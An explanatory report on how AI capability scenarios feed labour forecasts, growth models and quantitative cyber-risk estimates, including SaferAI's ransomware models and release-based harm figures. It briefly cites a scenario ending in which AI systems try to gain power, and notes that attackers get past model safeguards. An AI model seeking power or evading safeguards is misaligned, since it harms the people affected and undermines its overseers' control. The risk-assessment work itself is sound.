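Suppose a labour economist wants to estimate British unemployment in 2030 and chooses Transformation Economy as the scenario. The scenario already specifies that AI has pushed unemployment to the level of a recession and that only half of the people it replaced have found new work. If the economist's model produces a milder outcome, it contradicts the scenario. Adjusting the model to match would only reproduce the scenario's assumption and make it look like a finding.

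Deleting the sentence on unemployment would not solve the problem, because other parts of the story follow from it. In Transformation Economy, lost wages reduce consumer spending, which cancels almost all the growth that AI was expected to bring. Tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises, and AI becomes the decisive issue in politics. The economist would have to find and remove all these effects, and two economists might remove different ones.

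Take-Off poses the same problem for a model of international conflict. It describes an arms race as tense as the Cold War, so the scenario already includes the conflict that the model is meant to calculate.

A scenario's numbers can also have consequences built into them, and these are harder to spot. The Centre for Future Generations estimated the computing power used for the largest AI training run in each year. At first it grows by a factor of 3.5 a year in Take-off and 2.5 in Plateau, and growth slows later in both. The centre then adjusted the figures to match its stories. In one ending of Arms Race, growth slows because China has invaded Taiwan and disrupted the supply of chips. In one ending of Take-off, growth speeds up in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to gain power.

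The compute figures in the Arms Race ending already include the effect of a war, though a researcher who took only those figures might think they were free of politics. If the researcher used them to estimate the chance of war, the estimate would depend on the assumption that war had broken out.

The centre's other measure is a score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven AI research tasks on which 1 represents a strong reference solution. The best AI score in 2024 was 0.75. The centre raised this score by 0.05 to 0.1 at a time in its slower scenarios and by 0.2 to 0.25 in its faster ones, again interrupting the rise for events in the story. The centre calls these figures demonstrations and considers the differences between scenarios more informative than any single value.

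Whether something counts as a consequence depends on the model that uses the scenario. The Federal Reserve can specify an unemployment rate because unemployment is only an input to its models of bank losses. A labour economist could likewise take the level of international cooperation from the UK set, because it affects the supply of chips and the economist's model doesn't calculate it. A conflict researcher whose model does calculate cooperation could not. Before using a set, a modeller can list everything the model will calculate and check whether the scenario already includes any of it, or anything that follows from it.

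A scenario set meant for many models therefore has to leave out anything that any of them calculates. In practice, that leaves little except capability, price and access. The three scenarios that Karger and colleagues gave to forecasters come close to meeting this requirement.

### Why policymakers may still want whole stories

The Government Office for Science and the Centre for Future Generations could reply that they were not writing inputs for models. A minister can't do much with the information that AI will complete 24-day software tasks, but can plan for a scenario in which half of the displaced office workers are still unemployed, tax revenue is falling and voters are angry. The scenario also brings together effects that separate models would miss. A labour model might estimate the job losses and a budget model the lost taxes, but neither would predict that a populist party then campaigns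 to ban AI in hospitals.

Stories also suit the exercises that the Government Office for Science recommends. In one, officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In another, they test an existing plan in all five futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. A related technique, scenario discovery, searches many runs of a model for such conditions. The exercises are meant to reveal weak plans, and a story can do this even if nobody could defend its figures.

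The Department of Health and Social Care used the UK scenarios in this way. It assumed AI would be very capable and asked how the health system would use it, pay for it and depend on foreign suppliers. It took Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about the results. Capability was the least interesting of the six factors to the department, so a set that varied only capability would have helped it little. But by leaving out the two slower scenarios, the department gave up the chance to see which plans would fail if AI progressed less than expected.

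The department adapted the stories, however. It kept access, security, adoption and cooperation as factors but reinterpreted them for health care. It dropped job displacement as a factor and instead treated the workforce as one of the effects to examine in each scenario, as an economist would.

Whether a scenario set offers clean inputs or whole stories depends partly on how its designers arrange the material. The UK report has an annex that describes its three capability levels without the economics and politics, and the Government Office for Science invites departments to use the annex by itself. At the middle level, for example, AI can finish tasks that take an experienced person a month or longer, but people still set the general direction. The annex has few numbers and no year-by-year path, so a modeller would have to add both. The OECD's capability scores and task lengths could supply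 some of the numbers, if someone first checked that "a month" means the same thing in both sets.

Designers could publish the capability paths first, with dates and units, and then write several stories for each path. They would list what each story adds to its path, such as an unemployment rate or a trade war. Ministers could read the stories, and a labour economist could use the underlying path to calculate the unemployment rate.

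## Running forecasts and economic models on fixed AI scenarios

Economists can read a capability scenario and judge, with past technologies in mind, how it would affect growth or jobs. They can also turn the scenario into numbers and enter them in a formal model.

### Two early exercises

In 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, held a workshop where participants built four scenarios and then made forecasts on questions about risk and policy. In October 2024 Metaculus and the research group Convergence Analysis held the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston, with funding from the same institute. They gave 30 economists, AI policy experts and forecasters three finished scenarios for 2030. In the scenario with the least capable AI, language models were better than in 2024 but still needed people to direct them. In the middle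 one, AI outperformed people at 95% of well-defined tasks. In the highest, it outperformed them at all mental work and could take over nearly any job.

Participants wrote about how each scenario would affect society, and described unemployment as high as 40% in the highest scenario. But their numerical forecasts for 2030 were for only a 2% rise in global unemployment and 9% fewer programmers.

The two results are compatible because participants based their numerical forecasts on their own expectations about AI rather than assuming any of the scenarios. Without forecasts of the same figures under each scenario, nobody can tell whether participants thought the highest scenario was unlikely or expected it to do little damage by 2030.

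### The scenarios and the people who used them

Karger and colleagues filled this gap by asking each participant for the probability of each scenario, forecasts under each one, and an unconditional forecast that reflected all their beliefs. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers took part. They also recruited 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of very accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so they gave more weight to economists from underrepresented regions and experience levels. Such weighting cannot correct the results if economists with unusual views on AI were more likely to respond.

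The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is about as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. The table shortens the original wording.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's, but few original solutions | Rapid advances in areas such as solar cells, with human assistants | Years of research finished in days, weeks or months |
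| Freelance software work | About half of 8-hour jobs | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Publishable with ordinary editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some modern homes, more slowly than most people | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Do so in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |
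| Self-driving cars | Cannot yet drive everywhere | Drive anywhere a person can | Also drive off-road, and are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

### What the economists expected

On average the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The next table shows their median forecasts for the United States. Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

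| | Recent value | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, 2025–2029 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Annual growth, 2045–2049 | | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 62.6% | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2030 | 71.2% | 73.2% | 72.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% |
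| Wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | | 75.0% | 73.1% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Even under the rapid scenario, the median economist expected growth that the United States has seen before. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. The other groups expected faster growth than the economists did for 2045–2049 under that scenario: 4.0% among superforecasters, 4.5% among the public and 5.3% among AI experts. Karger and colleagues use "AI experts" to mean the company and policy groups combined.

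In their written reasons, the economists mostly cited the delay between having a technology and benefiting from it. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Their adoption forecasts show how long they thought this delay would last. Under the rapid scenario, they expected people to use generative AI for 24% of working hours at the start of 2030 and 62% in 2050.

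The median forecasts don't show how uncertain the economists were. Under the rapid scenario, the median economist's range for growth in 2045–2049 was 1.0% to 7.0%, with a 10% chance of lower growth and a 10% chance of higher growth.

Comparing scenarios also gives an estimate of how many jobs would be lost to AI. Forecast labor force participation in 2050 is 4.2 percentage points lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. Among about 270 million people of working age or older, that is about 11 million fewer workers, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million. They warn that the two scenarios probably differ in more than AI. For example, if rapid progress requires cheap energy and peace around Taiwan, an economist who assumes rapid progress will tend to assume those conditions too. The difference between two conditional forecasts therefore doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

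The survey also kept policy separate, asking participants to estimate how six policies would affect growth and participation, first under their own expectations about AI and then under the rapid scenario. The median economist thought that paying for retraining would raise participation in 2030 by 0.5 points under their own expectations and by 1 point under the rapid scenario. A guaranteed government job would raise it by 2 points under their own expectations and by 1 point under the rapid scenario. An estimate of either policy's effect is therefore of little use unless it specifies a capability scenario.

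In February 2026, a separate group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, considered the same scenarios. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey. But the growth forecast for 2025–2029 under that scenario hardly differed, at 3.0% compared with 3.3%. The panel had different members and answered later than many participants in the main survey, so the cause of the higher probability is unclear. The two groups of economists clearly disagree about AI progress but largely agree about its near-term effect on growth.

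### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether the economists disagreed with one another mainly about AI progress or mainly about its effects. They used variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then:

**Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])**

The first term is the average variance of growth within a scenario. The second is the variance between the scenarios' average growth rates. Both terms combine each forecaster's own uncertainty with disagreement between forecasters, so each has to be split again.

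The forecasts from Anna and Ben, the two economists who expect growth of 3% and 7%, show why the extra split matters. Ben gives fast AI progress a 50% chance, and expects growth of 12% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Suppose first that Anna agrees with him about growth in each scenario but gives fast progress only a 10% chance. Averaging their probabilities gives fast progress a 30% chance, and the variance between scenarios is 0.3 × 0.7 × (12 − 2)² = 21. Each economist's probability is 20 percentage points from the average, so their disagreement contributes 0.2² × (12 − 2)² = 4. The remaining 17 comes from each economist's own uncertainty about how fast AI will progress.

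Now suppose Anna also gives fast progress a 50% chance but expects it to bring only 4% growth. The table compares the two cases, assuming both economists are certain about growth once they know the scenario.

| Part of the variance | Anna doubts AI progress | Anna doubts AI's effects |
|---|---|---|
| Inside scenarios, own uncertainty | 0 | 0 |
| Inside scenarios, disagreement | 0 | 8 |
| Between scenarios, own uncertainty | 17 | 9 |
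| Between scenarios, disagreement | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 17 |

If Anna and Ben disagree about AI's effects, they make different forecasts for the same scenario. If they disagree about AI progress, they assign the scenarios different probabilities. But even when they disagree only about AI progress, most of the variance between scenarios comes from uncertainty they share.

The real survey gave these shares for the economists:

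| Part of the variance | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 | Wealth share, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside scenarios, own uncertainty | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% | 79.0% |
| Inside scenarios, disagreement | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% | 19.0% |
| Between scenarios, own uncertainty | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Between scenarios, disagreement | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

*Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a Twitter thread on the study. According to the thread, disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 5.2% of the variance, the share that lies between scenarios. This is about right for growth, where the between-scenario share is 5.1% for 2025–2029 and 5.3% for 2045–2049. For other outcomes, it ranges from almost nothing for household income to 6.1% for the wealth share in 2030.

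The explanation Marginal Revolution quotes is wrong, though. Nearly all of the 5.2% comes from each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur, like the 17 in the example. Disagreement between economists about AI progress accounts for only 0.3% of the variance in growth, while disagreement about what happens within a scenario accounts for 16.1%.

### How far the conclusion holds

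Karger and colleagues conclude from these shares that economists disagree mainly about AI's effects. But the economists also disagreed a good deal about AI progress. A quarter gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

Disagreement about the probability of rapid progress makes little difference to growth forecasts because the average economist expects rapid progress to add so little to growth. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13.3-point gap in probability moves the overall forecast by only 0.13 points. If it added ten points, the forecast would move by 1.3 points. The small share attributed to AI progress therefore partly reflects these economists' beliefs about how much AI progress affects growth.

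Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters mostly disagree about AI itself. His argument also covers people who expect much faster growth, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include those with the most extreme forecasts. They also capped growth forecasts at 10% when pooling them, to stop a few outliers from dominating the variance. The cap affects the people for whom the probability of rapid progress matters most. Adding the AI experts to the economists changes little, however. Disagreement about AI progress then accounts for 0.4% of the variance in growth for 2025–2029, and disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 15.5%.

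The split also has only two scenarios. Participants gave a full range of outcomes only for the rapid scenario and for their unconditional forecast, so Karger and colleagues had to combine slow and moderate into one. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 10% chance, and both expect growth of 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. If one gives slow progress a 60% chance and the other 17%, the first expects growth of 2.2% under the combined scenario and the second expects 2.5%. They disagree only about how likely slow and moderate progress are, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about AI's effect on growth.

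A rough estimate suggests this error is small. If the economists' probabilities for slow progress followed a bell curve with the published quartiles, and everyone shared the median growth forecasts, the error would account for about 2 of the 16.1 points. Disagreement about effects would still be by far the larger part.

The scenarios specify what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the first growth question covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. Nearly a year of that period had passed before the survey began. An economist who expected enormous effects from the rapid scenario could still forecast ordinary growth by assuming that the best systems would arrive in the last few months of 2030.

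The scenarios specify almost nothing about AI progress between 2030 and 2050. One economist may assume that the rapid scenario's systems keep improving for another 20 years, and another that they level off in 2031. If the first expects participation of 45% in 2050 and the second 58%, the calculation counts the whole difference as disagreement about AI's effects. For participation, the share of disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050, and nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from different assumptions about AI after 2030. The conclusion is therefore weaker for 2050 than the percentages suggest.

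Even for 2030, the rapid scenario includes everything from systems slightly better than the moderate description to systems far beyond any human expert. Participants may also have weighed the abilities differently. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in the last month of the survey, already longer than the 8-hour software jobs in the slow scenario, but robots had made much less progress. Participants who gave most weight to software could therefore label the same future differently from those who gave most weight to robots.

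Karger and colleagues checked for this by reading the participants' explanations. Those who departed from the descriptions usually assumed faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This similarity is some evidence that they interpreted the text the same way, but it doesn't show that they pictured equally capable systems, because people rarely write down how far beyond the moderate scenario they think AI has gone.

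The participants' probabilities may also be closer together than their real opinions, because the question included an earlier expert panel's average answers for the three scenarios (29.8%, 47.9% and 22.3%). Some participants probably moved towards those figures, although the economists' average for rapid progress, 14.0%, was well below the panel's.

The study gives good evidence that these economists would still disagree about growth in the next few years if they agreed on one set of scenario probabilities. It gives much weaker evidence that they would still disagree about 2050 if they had the same AI systems in mind. A follow-up could test this by extending the capability paths to 2050 and dividing the rapid scenario into narrower ones. If the forecasts under each scenario moved closer together, some of the apparent disagreement about AI's economic effects was really disagreement about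 what AI would be able to do.

### Formal models with assumed AI

Survey participants can fill gaps in a scenario with their own judgement, but a formal model needs a number for every input. A simple growth model based on tasks might use this approximation:

**productivity gain = share of costs in tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where firms use it × average cost saving**

Suppose AI can do tasks that make up 20% of the economy's costs, firms use it for a quarter of them, and it cuts the cost of those by 30%. Productivity rises by 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 1.5%, or about 0.15% a year over ten years. If AI can do tasks that make up 60% of costs, firms use it for half of them, and it cuts the cost of those by 50%, the gain is 15%, or about 1.4% a year. These figures are invented, but they show how the same equation can produce both a cautious forecast and a bold one.

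The published models that Karger and colleagues review differ even more. Daron Acemoglu assumes that AI can do few valuable tasks reliably and finds that it adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel start from an estimate of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with extra software and get 0.5 to 1.3 points. In Anton Korinek's model, AI can do the work of most people, and productivity growth can exceed 18% a year.

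Karger and colleagues note that Acemoglu is sceptical and Korinek and Philip Trammell are optimistic partly because they make different assumptions about AI and its adoption, though they use the same economic mechanisms. Cunningham holds a similar view. Published models may therefore differ largely because of their assumptions about AI, even if the surveyed economists disagree mainly about its effects, so a common set of scenarios would help most with the models.

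Modellers could use a common set of scenarios in task-based models fairly easily, but someone would first have to translate it. These models need to know what share of the economy's costs AI could affect, and a scenario that says "AI can do almost all five-day software jobs" doesn't give that share. In one published method, people go through the tasks in each occupation and judge whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes. Researchers could repeat this for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and publish three lists of tasks. Every modeller could then start from the same lists and add their own assumptions about adoption and savings, so any remaining disagreement between models would come from their economics.

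Fixed AI scenarios are harder to use in models that calculate AI progress themselves. In some growth theories, AI automates research, which produces better technology and faster growth. Epoch AI's *GATE* and the climate model DICE-AI both calculate how much the economy invests in AI. A modeller could replace these calculations with a fixed capability path, but would lose the feature the model was built to study.

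A climate model that doesn't calculate AI investment could use the scenarios by taking electricity demand as an input. The economists in the survey also forecast AI's share of American electricity use, which was about 1% in 2024. Their median forecasts for 2030 were 2.3% under slow progress, 4.9% under moderate and 7.4% under rapid. For 2050 they were 5.0%, 8.3% and 15.0%. A climate modeller could take electricity use and economic growth from the same scenario, add an assumption about how power stations will meet the extra demand, and calculate emissions.

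In that case the climate model would take economists' conditional forecasts as inputs rather than the capability scenario. Two climate teams that used only the median forecasts would get comparable results, but both would leave out the economists' disagreement. Running the model on low and high forecasts as well would show how much that disagreement affects the emissions.

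## From a capability scenario to an estimate of risk

Forecasts of harm from AI, like forecasts of growth, combine a guess about AI progress with a guess about its effects. Risk assessors can separate the two by first estimating the harm at a given level of capability, without a date, and then taking the dates from a scenario.

### Harm by capability level

Let C(t) be the capability path and R(C) the expected harm per year at capability level C. Then:

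**expected harm in year t = R(C(t))**

Specialists in security or biology estimate R, and a scenario supplies C.

Climate researchers do the same with global warming levels. The IPCC's 2021 report estimated that extreme heat that occurred once a decade before industrialisation would occur about four times a decade at 1.5°C of warming and five to six times at 2°C. Researchers then use emissions scenarios to estimate when the world will reach each level. Warming passes 2°C around the middle of the century in an intermediate emissions scenario and about ten years earlier in a very high one. A new emissions scenario changes those dates but not the estimates of extreme heat at each warming level.

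This works for heat because the number of hot days depends mostly on how warm the world is, and very little on how it got there. Sea level also depends on how long the warming has lasted, because oceans and ice sheets take centuries to respond. If the world reached 2°C in 2050 and stayed there, the sea would still be higher in 2100 than in 2050. Harm from AI may likewise depend on more than the capability level.

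In a hypothetical example of the arithmetic, a country wants to know what one type of cyberattack will cost it from 2027 to 2030. Its security specialists estimate four factors at three levels of AI capability.

| Capability | Attackers | Attempts each per year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 2 | 5% | $1.0m | $10m |
| Level 1 | 120 | 3 | 8% | $1.2m | $34.56m |
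| Level 2 | 150 | 4 | 12% | $1.5m | $108m |

At level 2, no factor is more than 2.4 times its baseline value, but together the factors multiply the yearly loss by almost 11. The country then takes three capability paths from a scenario set. On the slow path, attackers can use level 1 systems from 2030. On the moderate path, they can use level 1 systems from 2028 and level 2 systems from 2030. On the rapid path, they can use level 1 systems from 2027 and level 2 systems from 2028.

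| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $10m | $10m | $10m | $35m | $65m |
| Moderate | $10m | $35m | $35m | $108m | $187m |
| Rapid | $35m | $108m | $108m | $108m | $359m |

The moderate and rapid paths have the same loss in 2030, but the rapid path's total loss over the four years is almost twice as large, which figures for 2030 alone would not show. If new evidence moved level 2 on the moderate path from 2030 to 2029, that path's total loss would rise to $261m. Calculating the new total would require no further input from the security specialists.

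### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Few researchers have tried to estimate R(C) for a real harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report on the subject, finds few publications that propose a method. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that researchers often describe the routes to a harm in one line of work and estimate its size in another. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do both for cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The paper's lead authors work at SaferAI, which studies how to measure and manage AI risk. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general method, which has six steps.

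1. Choose the risks. The team sorted attacks by attacker, target and type of attack, and kept nine combinations. They range from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Build a model of each one from four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the baseline, which is the yearly loss if AI gives attackers no real help.
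4. Choose indicators of AI capability, in this case scores on two benchmarks.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the answers into a range of yearly losses.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files and demand payment. Its baseline is 10 groups × 200 attempts per group a year × a 6.4% chance of success × $0.8m per successful attack, or about $102m a year. The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at each step of an attack, since the attack fails if any step fails. The data behind these numbers are poor. Criminals don't publish their failures, victims often keep quiet, and one source's average ransom was about four times another's.

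To choose indicators, the team looked at more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on a language model to mark the answers. It kept Cybench, which has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. In the risk models, an AI system's capability level is the hardest task it can complete. An expert therefore reads a description of a task and estimates, for example, how many groups would attempt this kind of attack if AI could do that task and every easier one.

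The experts took part in a Delphi study, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them, and then estimate again. The team approached 43 security specialists, and nine took part. In each round, each expert gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five tasks. Each set contained a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two limits.

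This workload limited the human panel to the model of ransomware in small firms. For the other eight models, the team simulated experts by instructing the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked all the resulting values for plausibility.

The team could compare human experts with simulated ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, which is inconsistent if AI can do the easier tasks as well. The differences between human and simulated estimates multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the simulated one. If the human panel is nearer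 the truth, the other eight models, which rely on simulated experts, may badly understate AI's effect.

### Combining the experts' estimates

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would throw away the ranges. It would also give too low an average, because a best guess is usually the most likely value, and for something like the number of attackers the range stretches much further up than down. For quantities, the team used a distribution with this average:

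**average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6**

An expert who thinks there are most likely 200 attackers, but possibly as few as 50 or as many as 650, expects 250 on average.

The team combined the factors by Monte Carlo sampling. A computer picks a random value for each factor from an expert's ranges and multiplies the values to get one possible yearly loss. It repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses.

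In each round, the computer takes all the values from the same expert. This matters when one expert's estimates are high for every factor. Suppose one expert expects 10 attackers with 100 attempts each, and another expects 30 attackers with 300 each. Averaging each factor first gives 20 × 200 = 4,000 attempts. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 1,000 and 9,000 attempts, an average of 5,000.

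### Results at three capability levels

Murray and colleagues report results for the baseline, for the best AI of late 2025, and for "saturation", where AI can do every task on the Cybench and BountyBench benchmarks. They based the late-2025 level on systems that solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In seven of the nine models, the expected loss was higher with late-2025 AI than at the baseline, and higher still at saturation.

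The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, where the expected loss fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the very high losses and lowered the average. Part of the fall may therefore come from how the simulated experts handle uncertainty.

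No single factor explains the increases across the models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. The simulated experts attributed this to limited infrastructure and the risk of arrest.

The paper gives full dollar figures for ransomware in small firms. The yearly losses below come from the simulated experts.

| AI capability | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
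|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI of late 2025 | $9m | $103m | $1,749m |
| Saturated benchmarks | $30m | $196m | $2,910m |

The most likely loss nearly doubles between the two levels. The baseline of $102m is a simple product of best estimates, while the $103m is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. The closeness of the two figures therefore doesn't show that the AI of 2025 made no difference.

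At the late-2025 level, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider the estimates more useful for comparisons, such as choosing which defences to strengthen first. The comparisons also need care, since eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts. The nine losses don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks, because each model covers a narrow type of attack. The experts also estimated average losses, which are a poor guide to the chance of a rare disaster.

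The models are still a working example of R(C), and anyone who disagrees with a result can find the factor responsible. To put dates on the results, an assessor needs a scenario that specifies when AI will complete particular Cybench and BountyBench tasks, which a scenario written in time horizons doesn't do. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each task, but METR times ordinary professionals, so an assessor would have to convert between the two measures.

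### Bands instead of exact figures

Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades to estimate the risk of rare disasters. For a nuclear power station, they trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core and calculate the probability of each. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent in the Apollo space programme and later spread to the nuclear, chemical and waste industries.

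Engineers can draw on failure rates for valves and pumps, but an AI model has no such parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that it may also fail in ways its designers never listed. They compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

This version of the method makes three changes. Assessors start from a systematic list of what the AI system knows and can do, so they don't examine only the dangers people already talk about. They then trace how each item could lead to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Finally, they break uncertain scenarios into smaller parts, rate each part against reference examples, and write down every assumption. The ratings are broad bands, such as powers of ten, because the evidence can't support exact probabilities.

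Bands suit SaferAI's ransomware estimates, which range from under $10m to over $1 billion. But bands that each span a power of ten would hide an important increase in the most likely loss, from $103m in late 2025 to $196m at saturation, because both figures fall between $100m and $1 billion. An assessor who wants to compare capability levels could give a band for the loss and a separate estimate of how much it changes from one level to the next.

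### When one capability level does different amounts of harm

R(C) can be no more reliable than the scale used to measure C. By July 2026, AI models solved about 93% of Cybench, so *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) ruled it out as an indicator. Only seven months earlier, SaferAI had used a fully solved Cybench to represent future AI. The experts' estimates refer to particular tasks, so switching to a harder benchmark requires a new round of estimates.

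Defences also change, but Murray and colleagues left out improvements in defence because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. In the invented example, suppose defenders cut the chance of a successful attack by 20% each year from 2028. The four-year losses fall from $65m to $42m on the slow path, from $187m to $115m on the moderate path, and from $359m to $245m on the rapid path. Harm then depends on the date as well as the capability level. Level 2 systems cost the country $86m a year if attackers get them in 2028, but $55m a year if they get them in 2030.

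The remedy is to make defence a separate input, D(t). Specialists would estimate the risk R(C, D) at, for example, three levels of capability and two of defence, and a scenario would supply the paths of C and D over time. Defenders use AI too, so the two paths have to be consistent. A scenario in which AI finds software flaws much faster but nobody uses it to repair them would need an explanation.

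Access needs an input of its own. SaferAI's models assume that attackers can use everything an AI system is capable of, on the grounds that people still manage to get around the safeguards of leading models. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability of getting such access once safeguards improve. Developers can also restrict who gets a new system while older ones remain in circulation, which this formula allows for:

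**yearly harm = R(C₁, D) + a × [R(C₂, D) − R(C₁, D)]**

C₁ is the capability available to anyone, C₂ is that of the restricted system, and a is the share of the extra harm that remains despite the restriction. Suppose that on the rapid path developers offer level 2 systems only to vetted customers during 2028, and that this prevents 90% of the extra harm. With defences unchanged, the loss in 2028 is 34.56 + 0.1 × (108 − 34.56), or about $42m instead of $108m. The four-year total falls from $359m to $292m. The restriction can't reduce the 2028 loss below $34.56m, because attackers still have level 1 systems.

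Some harms also require several capabilities at once. Anterola and colleagues split the development and use of a biological weapon into six stages, all of which must succeed. In some stages the main obstacle is information, which language models are good at providing. In others it is materials, equipment or practical laboratory skill.

Suppose a harm has two stages that depend on information, each with a 50% chance of success, and two practical stages with chances of 2% and 5%. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.025%. An AI system that makes both information stages certain to succeed raises this to 0.1%. If a later system also raises each practical stage to 20%, the overall chance is 4%, 40 times higher than with the first system. A general capability index could rise by the same amount with each system, so for such harms the scenario has to give a level for each relevant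 ability, and R has to take them all as inputs.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities can also understate the risk. If a stage has two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try both has a 19% chance of getting through.

There is little evidence to base the numbers on for biology. Anthropic tested whether its models helped people write better laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but Anthropic judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and may not detect such differences. Anterola and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet put a defensible number on how AI changes this risk, partly because there is no record of comparable attacks to check an estimate against.

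### Common thresholds for AI companies

AI companies have rules that link capability to safeguards, but they are hard to compare. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues examined, OpenAI's threshold for hacking described what a model can do, Google DeepMind's referred to additional harm "at severe scale", and Anthropic had none. Anterola and colleagues use SaferAI's approach to translate such rules into expected yearly harm, then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how a developer releases the system.

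They applied this to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The table shows their estimates of how much such a system would add to worldwide cybercrime losses, which they put at $500 billion a year without AI.

| Who can use the system | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone can use it online | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone can use it online, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
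| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | under $0.01 billion |

Most of the inputs, including all the release factors, are the team's own judgements, and the worldwide total could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The team compares the results with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on frontier AI, but that figure applies to damage from a single incident, while the estimates are annual totals for many small crimes.

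The estimate for open online access stays far above $1 billion even at the lowest worldwide total. If better defences cancel all the added harm from low-skilled attackers, it is still about $18 billion. The estimate for vetted customers is much less reliable because it depends on untested assumptions about how well a company can keep criminals out.

The results could change considerably depending on how the success rate is estimated. For attacks on large organisations, the paper uses a rate of 60%, because Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying the estimated chances of success at each step gives 8.4% instead. The paper notes this sevenfold gap but does not resolve it.

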